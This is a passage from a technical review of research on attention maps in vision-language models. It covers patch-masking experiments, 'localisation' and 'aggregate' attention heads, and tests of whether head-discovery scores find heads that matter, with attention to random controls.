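They then masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, and they concluded that attention is causally necessary although its shape doesn't predict correctness. The main text does not report a drop for Qwen2-VL or a control that masked a random 30% of patches. The control matters because in *AnswerMap*, greying out a random 12.5% of the picture changed 8.2% of correct answers on TextVQA. Some of the 8 to 11 points may therefore come from losing nearly a third of the picture, regardless of where the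 attention was.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the same correlations and drops a month later. It is not an independent replication, because all seven of the May paper's authors are among the June paper's nine, and both papers use the same code and the same 3,090 questions. In the June paper, each model's hidden-state score is also identical on two different benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

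### A module built to find regions

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao got a much larger effect by masking regions chosen by a component they had trained for the purpose. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), they added a small "visual grounder" to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes something to check in the image, the grounder uses that text to guide its attention over the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model uses in its later reasoning. The last stage of training rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus if the grounder's map resembled one from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

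They tested the grounder's map on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in images.

| What they masked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8 |
| The same number of regions, chosen at random | 77.7 |
| The regions with the most grounder attention | 36.5 |

Together with the random control, the 47-point drop is good evidence that the map marks the regions needed for the answer, but weaker evidence that the model got its answer through the grounder's attention. The mask hides those regions from the whole model, including its ordinary layers. The original model scored 79.6% without the grounder, so those layers can supply most of the answers on their own. If a question asks for the colour of a small flag, painting over the flag should make the question hard to answer whether the model, an object detector or a person chose the spot.

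Zhu and colleagues could have separated these cases by leaving the picture intact and moving the grounder's attention elsewhere. Because of the bonus for matching SigLIP, the map also partly reflects SigLIP's estimate of relevance, much as captioning models trained on boxes reflect the boxes.

An attention map can also highlight the right part of an image when the model's description is wrong. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare pairs of nearly identical images. In some examples the model attended to the place that had changed but described the change incorrectly.

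### Heads that find the named object

Averaging over all heads may hide a few useful ones. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding* (2025), Kang and colleagues looked for "localisation heads", which put much of their weight on the image and concentrate it in a compact area. Maps from only three of these heads were enough to locate a described object about as well as models fine-tuned for that task.

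A head that reliably attends to the right object might still have no effect on the answer. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by switching off heads in a 12-layer transformer they had trained from scratch on dialogues about photographs. They looked for "aggregate" heads, which carry information from the patches inside an object's box to the token just before the object's name. A head qualified if at least 70% (90% in a stricter version) of its image-to-text influence, measured as weight times gradient, came from inside the box.

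Success was measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word. At the end of training, about 13 heads on average met the 90% standard. Switching them off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it only to 7.87.

So these heads matter more for predicting the word than other heads do. But the model was weak. If the logarithms are natural, a surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the correct word. Wu and colleagues found similar-looking heads in LLaVA-1.5, but only in a case study, and they describe testing such heads in full-sized models as an open problem.

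### Do the search scores find the right heads?

Researchers usually find such heads by scoring and ranking every head, for example by the average weight it gives to the relevant region. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied three choices in how such a score is computed on Qwen3-VL-8B and compared the resulting lists of the top 100 heads.

| What they changed | Heads that stayed in the top 100 (median) |
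|---|---|
| Nothing except which half of the images they used | 96–99 (range) |
| The kind of images | 84 |
| The kind of question ("Find the truck" or "What is happening in the third panel?") | 55 |
| The tokens whose attention they measured | 49 |

The last row refers to measuring attention from the final prompt token, the question tokens or the answer tokens. Two teams that measured from different tokens could both claim to have found the heads that locate objects, yet have only half of those heads in common.

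Kadir and Sonntag then tested their 12 lists in two ways. In the steering test, they showed the model a grid of four photographs and forced the chosen heads to attend to one of them. They measured how much more probable the correct option was when the heads attended to the correct photograph rather than a wrong one. No list did better than random heads from the same layers. One list scored 0.148, while the random sets it was compared with averaged 0.147 and individually ranged from −0.34 to 0.84.

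This undermines earlier evidence for particular heads. Kadir and Sonntag report that Gandikota and Bau validated their "gaze heads" by steering them and compared them with only one random set. With a range that wide, a single comparison can make almost any set of heads look special or useless. The conclusion applies to very strong steering, which pushes practically all of a head's weight onto the chosen region. A small trial with weaker steering suggested that several of the lists might stand out from random sets.

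The necessity test stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct option fell, minus the fall for an unrelated picture to remove the effect of general damage. The two lists built from requests such as "Find the truck", with attention measured from the question's tokens, scored 0.116 and 0.126, while the average for 250 random sets was close to zero. None of the lists based on attention from the final token beat its random sets. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall scored −0.002, so a head can attend heavily to the image without being necessary for this task.

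The result for the two successful lists held in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, though the scores were smaller, at 0.054 and 0.029.

### Old doubts and new ones

Several of these findings repeat what researchers had learned from models with a single attention layer. As in text classifiers, gradients are a better guide than raw attention weights to what affects the output, and something with a high weight can contribute little.

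With many attention layers, it becomes difficult to decide where to look for a map. Xu and colleagues took the weights from the step at which their model produced a word, and those weights at least determined the context vector for that word. Kadir and Sonntag tested the equivalent position in Qwen3-VL-8B by hiding the image from the 100 heads on their "most necessary" list at the final token only. The score was 0.000, compared with 0.140 when they hid the image at the tokens of the question and its answer options. Other heads could still attend to the image at the final token, but what these 100 heads supplied had entered the question's tokens earlier, so a map drawn at the moment of answering would miss it.

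This also makes another common observation harder to interpret. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to image tokens declines steadily as it reasons, and they concluded that this causes errors because the model loses access to the visual evidence. They may be right, but a model that has already copied the information it needs into its text tokens would show the same decline. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by hiding the image partway through the reasoning and checking whether the answers get worse.
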